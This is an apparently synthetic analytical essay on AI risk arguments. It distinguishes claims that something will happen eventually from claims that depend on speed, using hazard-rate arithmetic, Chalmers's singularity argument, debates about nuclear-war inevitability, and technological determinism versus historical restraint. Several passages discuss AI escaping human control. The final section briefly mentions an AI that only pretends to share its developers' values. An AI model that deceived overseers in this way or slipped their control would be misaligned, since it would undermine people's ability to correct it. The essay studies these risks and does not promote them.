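# Arguments that something will happen eventually, and arguments that depend on how fast: AI risk and present priorities

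## How to tell an "eventually" claim from a claim about speed

Much of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of predictions. Some state only that something will happen eventually, such as machines outperforming people at intellectual work or people losing control of a machine. Others are true only if the change comes quickly, or before some safeguard is ready. These two kinds of prediction need different evidence and support different decisions, but they are often worded the same way, because a sentence can say that something "will" happen without saying when.

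Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all of it. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, usually AGI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. People often confuse timelines with takeoff speed, but somebody can consistently expect AGI in eighty years and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year and superintelligence two generations after that.

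### One worry in four forms

Take the sentence "AI will escape human control". A writer might mean any of these by it:

| Form | The sentence with its timing made explicit |
|---|---|
| Eventual claim | At some time, people will lose control of an AI system and never regain it. |
| Dated claim | People will lose control of an AI system for good before 2040. |
| Too-fast claim | AI will pass from human level to superintelligence in less time than people need to notice a fault and correct it, and they will lose control as a result. |
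| Relative-rate claim | AI able to take control away from people will exist before anyone has methods that would prevent it. |

Evidence for the "eventually" claim helps answer whether such a system could exist at all, and whether the danger lasts for as long as people build AI or they could solve the problem permanently. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have little bearing on either question, and a decade without disaster is only weak evidence against the claim.

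The dated claim needs trends, forecasts and some account of what separates present systems from dangerous ones. Its merit is that anyone can check it once the date arrives. If the dated claim is true, the eventual claim is true as well, but even a perfect proof that control must fail one day would not show that it will fail by 2040.

The too-fast claim compares the length of takeoff with the time people need to find and repair a fault. Takeoff could be too short for that even if nobody builds AGI until 2300, so the claim doesn't depend on the date. A good statement of such a claim gives the range of speeds over which it should hold. For example, one defender of the case for AI risk writes in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* that a takeoff of under a decade seems fairly plausible, and that their arguments don't depend very sensitively on whether it takes closer to a month or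 closer to ten years. This leaves open whether the arguments would hold for a fifty-year takeoff.

The relative-rate claim requires measuring progress in AI capability and AI safety in comparable units. If both took ten times as long as people now expect, the dated claim would probably fail, but the relative-rate claim would be unaffected because both had slowed equally. The too-fast claim would be weaker, since human reaction times would not have slowed by the same factor.

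Mistakes usually happen when someone argues for one kind of claim and concludes with the other. You can spot this when the reasons include no date or duration (intelligence is physical, companies want profit, software has bugs) but the conclusion includes "soon" or "no time left".

### Chalmers's time clauses

*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, shows how to state such claims carefully. Its subject is the "intelligence explosion", an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

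In its simplest form, his argument includes no timing: AI+ will come, AI+ will lead to AI++, so AI++ will come. He then adds that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that, and he qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, and he adds up the time allowed for each step to get the time allowed for the conclusion. He chose these figures to be conservative, and notes that others would say days where he says decades.

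A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He avoids defining a defeater as whatever would prevent the singularity, because his conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that the singularity will happen unless something stops it. The same problem can arise when somebody calls an outcome inevitable "barring" certain exceptions, since the claim has no content if anything can count as an exception.

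The speed clause also needs its own support. Chalmers reconstructs Good's reasoning as an induction in which each system can create one significantly more intelligent than itself, so the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This does not establish how long each step takes. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain. A reader who rejects that premise can still accept that superintelligence will arrive eventually.

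For the same reason, Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so the infinite series would finish in four years if physics allowed it. He points out that either explosion could occur without the other, since machines might get faster without becoming more intelligent, or become more intelligent only slowly.

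Chalmers also lists dates that other people predicted. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay since marked obsolete, expected a singularity by 2021. Both predictions failed, but this doesn't weaken Good's reasoning, because no step of it contains a date. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

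Even the undated argument, though, depends on a rate. Its crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers how the thesis might fail through diminishing returns, with a 10% gain in intelligence yielding a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to a total of about 21%, so superintelligence never arrives even though every machine designs a better one.

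### What "eventually" assumes about rates

Risks that accumulate over time have the same structure, and the arithmetic is standard. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year. The chance of surviving one month is 0.99, and the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.99¹², or about 0.89. Because chances of survival multiply, their logarithms add, so it is easier to sum the hazards and then convert the total to a probability. Here the total, called the cumulative hazard or H, is 0.12. The chance of survival is exp(−H), again about 0.89, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), about 11%.

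If the hazard varies, H(t) is the sum of the hazard over every moment up to time t (its integral), and the probability of surviving to t is exp(−H(t)). That probability approaches zero only if H(t) grows without limit. If H(t) levels off, there is a chance that the event never happens, however long the world lasts.

The simplest case is a constant hazard, under which the probability of survival falls exponentially with a fixed half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI systems' chances of finishing long tasks. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the half-life is 693 years. Two other hazards also start at 0.1% a year but decline over time. One declines smoothly, halving every century. The other declines in proportion to 1/(1 + t/100), with t in years, so it falls to half its starting level after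 one century, a third after two and a quarter after three.

| Hazard, starting at 0.1% a year | Chance within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Falls as 1/(1 + t/100) | 7% | 21% | 100% |

For the hazard that halves, the sum over all time is 0.001 × 100 / ln 2, or 0.144, so the chance that the event ever happens is 1 − exp(−0.144), or about 13%. Two people can therefore agree on this year's danger, and that it is falling, and still disagree about whether the event is certain or improbable. A century of observation would hardly settle the disagreement, because the three hazards give nearly the same results over that period. In the last row, the event is certain in the long run, but its chance does not reach one half for about 102,000 years, so the certainty has no practical use.

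To say that something "will happen eventually" is therefore to say that its hazard will not fall fast enough for the sum to converge, and anyone who makes the first claim needs to argue for the second. Writers on nuclear war, who have discussed this for longer than writers on AI, sometimes state the assumption explicitly. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* includes it as a single word in brackets, saying that even a very low "(nondecreasing)" yearly likelihood brings near certainty over enough years.

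In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman argues that nuclear deterrence makes war inevitable, and compares it to Russian roulette. With a six-chambered revolver, the player soon dies. With a 600-chambered one, fired once a day, he has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the first month and may last several years, but he still dies eventually. Hellman counts every small war, false alert and drunken officer as another pull of the trigger. Cutting the world's 50,000 warheads to 25,000 would, he thinks, add chambers to the gun but leave war just as inevitable.

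This is right for a single cut, because a hazard halved once and then held constant still adds up without limit. Repeated cuts, however, can keep the total finite. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, Joseph Nye (2022) quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year people reduce it to 80% of what it was the year before, the total for all time is 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 5%.

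Nye also doubts the roulette model itself. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, a printing of the same essay, he grants that a purely accidental war might resemble a coin flip, but he thinks such wars are rare and adds that a limited accident could prompt changes that make a larger war less likely. He also argues that conditions are more likely to change over a longer period. These points are fair, but changed conditions can also raise the hazard, and Garwin's 80% is a demanding assumption because it requires the yearly danger to fall by about nine tenths every decade. Hellman's argument is weakest where he moves from "inevitable in the long run" to "virtually inevitable" over a century, because the second claim has a time limit. For the probability of war to reach even 95% in a hundred years, the hazard would have to average 3% a year. The roulette argument by itself can't supply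 that figure, though Hellman does offer other evidence of high danger, chiefly President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even.

The AI version of Hellman's argument is that each year some developer may slip, so sooner or later one will slip badly. This might be correct, but it depends on safety knowledge not reducing the hazard quickly enough. There is little evidence about that because, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

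### Snow's ten years

In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made a prediction that people still cite as a warning against alarm. The political scientist John Mueller reports it in two different ways in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). In the body of the book, Snow predicts that if America and the Soviet Union continue their nuclear arms race and speed it up, it is a "certainty" that a bomb will explode "within, at the most, ten years". In the preface, Mueller leaves out the condition and writes that an unnamed pundit was certain several weapons would go off within the decade. Claims can easily lose their conditions this way, even when the scholar repeating them gives the full version later in the same book.

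No bomb went off except in tests. Snow's prediction was conditional on the arms race continuing, and on any ordinary reading it did continue, so the prediction failed. Relations between the two powers improved after 1962, but Mueller notes that the arms control agreements of those years did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity, and both went on to build more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

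Snow's prediction was wrong about the rate. If "certainty" means a probability of 95%, then Snow was asserting a hazard of about 0.3 a year, and ten years without nuclear war are strong evidence against that. They are almost no evidence against a hazard of 0.1% a year, under which 99 decades in 100 would pass without one. By the time of Mueller's book, there had been no nuclear war for half a century. The chance of such a run is about one in twelve with a constant hazard of 5% a year, and about three in five with a hazard of 1%. The record rules out Snow's rate and is evidence against some rates well below it, but it is little evidence about whether nuclear war will happen eventually.

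Mueller's collection of failed alarms contains other forms of claim, which should be judged separately. In 1974, one scientist expected a nuclear explosion to kill many people every four or five years. That is close to a hazard rate, and if it had been right, the chance of no such explosion in the following thirty-five years would have been below one in a thousand. Einstein held that war was inevitable for as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. He gave no date, but he named the condition he thought would keep the hazard from fading, so a critic has to argue about sovereign nations rather than count peaceful years.

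### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

The hazard discussed so far builds up over time, but some dangers do not. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, an asteroid collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Transition risk comes from making a change, however long one waits before making it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats the two as separate cases in an economic model of growth and catastrophe.

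Advanced AI involves both state risk and transition risk. A model of a given capability poses a state risk every month it exists, because somebody may misuse it or it may slip out of control. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows poses a transition risk, and delaying the training by a year doesn't reduce that risk unless people learn something in the meantime. A pause would postpone the transition risk, but the state risk from existing models would continue.

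*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) illustrates the difference with a scenario whose figures are assumed, not measured. The chance of permanently losing human control during the takeoff period is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, half from state risk and half from transition risk. If developers spend twice as long at each level of capability and learn nothing from it, the state risk doubles, the transition risk stays the same, and the chance of losing control rises to about 87%. If the extra time instead lets safety researchers halve every hazard from the start, the chance falls to about 65%. Whether the slowdown raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how productive safety work is, which the claim "AI will escape control eventually" does not specify.

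Transition risk also changes what "eventually" can mean, because its hazard adds up over steps in capability, not over years. If only a limited number of steps are dangerous, or if each is sufficiently safer than the one before, the total hazard is finite and disaster is not certain even in an unlimited future. The roulette argument assumes a risk that is repeated forever, so it does not apply to a transition that happens only once.

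### The order of steps

Once a claim's timing is explicit, the claim can be tested, and the order of the tests matters. The first test is whether the eventual part is true, starting with whether anyone is bound to build advanced AI at all, because a claim that is false at every speed needs no further work. The second is whether the claim still holds if the same events take a month, a decade or a century. Only claims that depend on speed require an estimate of how fast AI and AI safety are really moving, based on measurements and forecasts. The last question is what to do now, since the answer depends on the earlier results and on how much work done now can still change the outcome.

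## Checking the claim that advanced AI is bound to be built

Most predictions about advanced AI assume that somebody will build it. Some people defend this assumption with the general principle that humanity eventually develops whatever technology physics allows. Others point to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and to bans that failed. Both arguments support the claim that advanced AI will be built eventually, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will arrive or who will build it.

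### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the technological completion conjecture. A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone can build it yet.

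Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills. Funding a field brings its capabilities sooner, but neglected capabilities still come later, once general progress has made them so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere.

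Difficulty of the first kind seems unlikely for AI, since brains are physical systems and already do this work. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a line of sceptics who deny that anything non-biological can be intelligent, going back to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn in the 1980s. Their objection matters less than it seems to for most arguments about risk, because a machine that does an engineer's work has much the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

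The other possibility is permanent restraint, which is what supporters of a lasting ban on superintelligence hope for. Citing the conjecture doesn't refute them, because it presupposes that they will fail. Bostrom expects restraint to fail because the technology keeps getting easier to build, so the hazard rate (the yearly chance that somebody builds it) does not fall towards zero. That is plausible, but it leaves out the possibility that enforcement improves too. Bostrom himself says that one might accept the general idea without thinking the conjecture strictly true, and then look for exceptions.

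The claim also depends heavily on the condition that research does not "effectively cease", which could happen through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a halt imposed by a world authority. Anyone who says AGI will "eventually" be built is predicting that it will come before any of these. If each year brings a 1% chance that somebody builds AGI and a 0.1% chance that research ends for good, the chance that AGI comes first is about ten in eleven. If restraint cut the 1% to 0.1%, that chance would fall to one half, even though nobody had made AGI impossible.

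The conjecture includes no date. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or be replaced by a slow trickle of invention. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. In a shorter essay with the same title, *The Future of Humanity*, he asks people who doubt a future technology whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon, and he suggests timespans of fifty, two hundred and ten thousand years. A reader who is persuaded only at ten thousand years accepts that the technology will come eventually, but still has no reason to expect it within a lifetime.

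### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the historical argument in an unusually bold form. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not keep it from the valley floor. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

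1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, so the order of invention is largely fixed.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have had no contact arrive at the same technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
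4. Governments cannot permanently suppress a technology that gives its users quick and overwhelming advantages.
5. AI that replaces workers gives such an advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Somebody will therefore build AI that automates whole jobs.
6. Full automation will do far more good than harm, so people should hasten it.

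Even if full automation is inevitable, it does not follow that we should hasten it. If it is as good as its advocates believe, hastening it would be right even if people could prevent it, and if it is dangerous, its inevitability is no reason to hurry. The steps to test here are therefore the ones that lead to the conclusion that somebody will build it.

Some inventions depend on earlier ones, but this fixes less of the order than Barnett and colleagues' argument requires. Two lines of research, each with five inventions that must come in a set order, can still be interleaved in 252 ways. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, makes a similar point about computer security, where nothing in principle requires tools for attack to come before tools for defence. If one line is AI capability and the other is ways of controlling AI, a claim about their relative rates of progress is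 a claim about how they interleave.

### What simultaneous invention shows

The essay describes pairs of inventors who reached the same invention at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office, where clerks recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

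This is good evidence that one person achieves very little by abstaining. If Hall had taken up another trade, the world would have had his process in the same year. But both people in each pair were trying to make the invention, so these cases only show how long one person's abstention would delay it, not what happens when law, custom or lack of money stops everybody. Lists of this kind also leave out anything that everyone abandoned, because a technology that nobody built has no rival inventors.

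It is also unclear how typical the pairs are. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Merton had collected 261 examples by 1961, according to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. But Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that multiple discovery is possible, not how often it happens, because nobody compiling them surveyed discoveries in general. Potter reports that Clancy tentatively puts the rate of simultaneous scientific discovery at 2–3% and the chance that somebody will reinvent a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8%, though studies of inventions disagree widely.

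At a constant rate of 8% a decade, half of all missed inventions would still be missing after 83 years. The true wait would usually be shorter, since people seldom try to invent what they can already buy or read about. The rate for advanced AI must also be well above average, because many companies and several governments are pursuing it at once. If one laboratory withdrew, it would probably not delay advanced AI by much. The history of simultaneous invention doesn't show what would happen if all of them withdrew.

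Even when an invention is certain to come, it may be uncertain who will control it. The invention of the telephone led to a legal dispute between Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's design. (Roughly) Daily (2025), a blog that reprints part of Potter's essay, reports that the dispute cost millions of dollars before it ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

Barnett and colleagues also give an example from AI. They infer from the chip maker NVIDIA's sales that the computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The lag is short, but it begins only after other people had done a great deal to create the prerequisites. Drago lists some of their choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors promised OpenAI a billion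 dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. The size of that effect is a guess, but if he is right, people can change the date a great deal, which is compatible with the claim that general intelligence will be built eventually.

Some inventions have also come very late. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical computer, and Drago says nothing equal to it appeared again until at least the fourteenth century. Delays that long are hard to imagine for a profitable idea today, when far more people are looking for one.

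### Isolated societies and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, standing armies and tax collectors. This is fairly good evidence that large societies run into similar problems and solve them in similar ways.

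It is weaker evidence that they must adopt the same technologies. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations reached independently, but Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never on carts. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long and still carried their goods along it without carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago objects that people can push handcarts and that the Incas had llamas. Whatever the explanation, people who understood the principle of a useful technology left it unused for centuries.

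A determinist could answer that Mexico has wheels now. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, since any technology that is missing today might still appear later. That seems too harsh on claims that something will happen eventually, which can be well supported without a deadline. His objection is stronger against the restriction to technologies that offer an "overwhelming" advantage. People would have to measure the advantage in advance, because if they decide which advantages were overwhelming only after seeing which technologies spread, no case could count against the claim.

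Invaders brought the wheeled cart to Mexico, which also does not fit the essay's picture of isolated societies each finding the same solution.

### Competition as the mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a theory of why useful technologies spread whether or not people want them, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he answers the old argument against determinism that technology only opens a door and nobody has to walk through it. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". Most groups are free to ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group, so the technology can spread without any inventor or government intending it.

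This works only if there are independent rivals able to take something from one another. The Tokugawa shogunate restricted firearms in Japan for about 250 years, at a time when few foreign powers could threaten it. The advantage must also go to the group that adopts the technology, come soon enough for the others to feel its absence, and outweigh any harm the technology does to that group. An AI system that its owners cannot control might help them for a few years and then ruin them. Competition favours such a system only if the benefits come first or if the owners do not see the danger.

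Dafoe accepts that accounts stressing human choice and accounts stressing technological necessity can both be right, at different scales. Groups that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose out over centuries and across many societies, but a regulator or a handful of executives may decide what happens within one country and one decade.

The argument has another gap when the technology does not exist yet, because Dafoe's mechanism only explains why groups adopt something a rival already has. To conclude that somebody will build it, one must also assume that rivals will pay for development because they expect an advantage. This is clearly happening with AI, but it makes the process depend on what people believe.

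The essay's comparison with a stream also leaves out the possibility that humanity could come to act together. Societies have merged into larger units over time, from tribes to nations and some limited forms of global governance, and Bostrom's shorter essay considers where this might end. He calls a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level a "singleton". In the past, a country that stopped growing eventually faced invasion or pressure from countries that had not. A singleton would have no outside competitor, so it could leave a technology undeveloped for as long as it lasted. Bostrom warns that a singleton might also increase some risks.

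No such authority exists, though a treaty that bound every capable developer might be enough. Either would have to be in place before anyone built advanced AI. Whether advanced AI is inevitable therefore depends partly on a relative-rate claim about whether the ability to coordinate or the ability to build AI advances faster.

### Bans that failed and restraint that held

Barnett and colleagues cite three failed attempts to control a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not curtail Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. In all three cases the technology already existed, and authorities were trying to limit its spread or use. That is harder than keeping a technology from being built at all, because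 one leak can be enough. Even so, such controls sometimes last. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for at least three centuries after the Silk Road opened, although anyone who copied it could have made a fortune.

They also consider two technologies that people have held back. Nuclear power, they argue, was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. They think nuclear weapons are the better test because nothing can really substitute for them, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

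These replies are fair, and they fit Dafoe's mechanism. But the record on nuclear weapons is more mixed than the essay suggests, since states abandoned most of the thirty-odd weapons programmes they undertook or considered. One generation without cloning is little evidence that people will never clone, but it does show that restraint can last for decades, which is longer than most proposals to delay AI would require.

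AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects harder cases, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This definition excludes projects that were just unprofitable. The table lists the three cases the group has investigated and adds cloning.

| Technology | What people gave up | Why competition did not force it through |
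|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Other fuels do the same job, and much of the benefit is to public health |
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | Perhaps $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year | The benefit would be spread over the whole world |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | Covid vaccines more than a month earlier | A company might have gained little from the extra weeks |
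| Human cloning | Unknown | Any advantage would take decades or longer |

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa attributes restraint in geoengineering to social norms, which climate scientists and activists were able to enforce while the field was small. Cheap substitutes do not explain this case. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue geoengineering, since it is hard to say who could have collected the gains. Companies plainly expect large gains from AI, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be with AI.

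Korzekwa's account of nuclear power casts some doubt on Bostrom's expectation that neglected technologies keep getting easier. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so the industry learned more slowly how to build them cheaply. The high costs then discouraged further building. Restraint can reinforce itself like this if a technology improves mainly through use. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because a laboratory may be able to improve a model a great deal without releasing it.

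Restraint can also be fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI poses further difficulties. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look like one that updates a search engine. If a single AI system could endanger the world, AI would also need stricter controls than those on nuclear power, which tolerate an occasional failure.

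The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gathers many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), from weather control to radiological weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that nobody built are easy to forget. That is probably true, but a collection like his also tends to overstate restraint, since some of the projects would have been useless or absurdly expensive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates the three cases it investigated from a longer list of merely plausible ones. Maas also cautions that past restraint was easier when a project had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, or when a single institution owned it, and that neither is true of AI.

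One of his examples comes from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, gave up on a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Other researchers carried on, and the goal later returned with far more funding. Most of the evidence on restraint is similar. It shows that people can delay a technology for a long time, but history is too short to show that they could delay it for ever.

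### How inevitability became a premise

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable entered the debate through predictions about accelerating technology, a history that Fisher and Severini trace. Few people now derive it from evidence about aluminium or the wheel. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published what Fisher and Severini consider the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. He held that people could be surer of the event than of the process that would cause it. Ten years later he gave competition as a further reason, arguing that the gains from superintelligence would be so large that people would do anything to be first.

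Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who treat a transformation by AI as certain from those who treat it as likely. They place Ray Kurzweil in the first group, along with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable". They place Bostrom in the second because he says openly that his forecast depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. But they suspect that the first group's certainty has influenced the second group's probabilities. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

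The history of a belief does not show that it is false, and Vinge may have been right. Fisher and Severini's more important argument here is that the belief can help to make itself true. A company that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it first, and so do its rivals once they see it trying. If AGI does become inevitable, they conclude, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The present race is therefore poor evidence that nothing could have prevented AGI, since companies are racing partly because they believe it is inevitable.

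### A fixed endpoint and an open path

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the endpoint, the date may not be fixed. They say that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, and that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". They also end with a job advertisement for people who want to help accelerate it. Drago finds this inconsistent, because nobody needs recruits for something that will happen anyway. That objection holds only if the date is fixed too, since recruits could make it happen sooner.

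If the date of AGI's arrival can change, so can the conditions at the time. Safeguards may be ready before or after the capabilities that need them. One company may be far ahead, or several governments may be level, and the laws in force may be strict or nearly absent. Yet the essay opens with the claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

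It is a mistake to infer "nobody can change this" from "nobody can stop this for ever". The mistake is easy to make because "inevitable" can mean either, and because "only delay" makes delay sound worthless before anyone has asked what people could do with the time. An argument is probably making this mistake if its evidence covers centuries but its conclusion covers the next few years. Whole civilisations may well develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", as the essay puts it, but that would still be true if there were a five-year gap between a dangerous capability and a way of controlling it.

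*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who is also a technological determinist, illustrates the difference with the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern distant colonies forever, so the United States, India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent. The United States won independence quickly by war, while Canada and Australia gained it gradually and peacefully. India's independence came with partition, which displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Someone could have correctly predicted that British rule would end in all four countries without foreseeing the partition of India.

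## Testing alignment arguments by changing the speed

Even if somebody eventually builds superintelligence, it doesn't follow that it will be dangerous. The usual arguments for danger combine two kinds of premise. Some describe what a superintelligence would be like whenever it arrived. Others describe how much people will have learned by then, which depends on how long they have. In 2025, researchers who agree about much of the danger argued about this combination of premises in the comments under *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

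### One year or thirty

We can separate the two sorts of premise by holding the final capability fixed and changing only the time it takes to get there. Suppose AI goes from roughly human level to a particular superintelligence in one year in one scenario, and in thirty years in another. For each premise, we then ask whether someone living through the thirty-year version would still have reason to believe it. If all the premises survive, the argument supports an eventual claim. If any necessary premise holds only in the one-year version, the argument is rate-dependent.

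Only AI should slow down in this exercise. Researchers, companies and regulators keep working at their usual pace, because if everything slowed equally, nobody would gain any time. A team that needs six months to find and repair a fault can do so twice in the one-year version and sixty times in the thirty-year version. The team might waste the extra time, but that objection is about how people use time and needs its own evidence.

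When the speed of progress is changed to test an argument, the AI at the end has to stay equally capable. People who find slow progress reassuring sometimes imagine that it ends in a weaker AI, which replaces the original claim with an easier one. You can usually tell because they give reasons why AI will never be able to do certain things, rather than reasons about time.

How long AI progress takes also doesn't determine how smooth it is. A thirty-year path could include one enormous jump after 29 years of little change, and a one-year path could consist of hundreds of small steps. Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, notes that the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolates a continuous trend and still arrives at an explosion in AI capability that kills everyone.

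The test also depends on when the thirty years begin. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that people who disagree about takeoff speed mostly disagree about what happens before superintelligence, so a slower takeoff means that AI transforms the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) objected that we can't treat the date of superintelligence as fixed and count back from it, and that a slow path might start only a little earlier than a fast one and finish much later. The test works under either assumption, but the person using it has to choose one, because a thirty-year path that began in 2000 leaves far less time than one that begins tomorrow.

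### Goals, and the means to them

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis doesn't refer to time, so if a superintelligence whose only goal is winning at chess is possible after a one-year takeoff, it is also possible after a thirty-year one. The thesis passes the test easily, partly because it is only about what is possible. A very capable AI could have terrible goals, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely that is.

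Moving from "could" to "will" requires an account of how AI systems acquire goals. MIRI argues that developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them, and that training tends to produce proxies for the intended goal. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food became available.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that some difference between an AI's values and one's own must be tolerable, since human beings differ in their values too, but nobody knows how much. Neural networks that learn faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose, and she thinks they might learn values about as well, unless training produces a system that only pretends to share them. If the final system is thirty years away, developers could compare many training methods before then, so the failings of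 today's methods are weaker evidence about that system than if it arrived next year.

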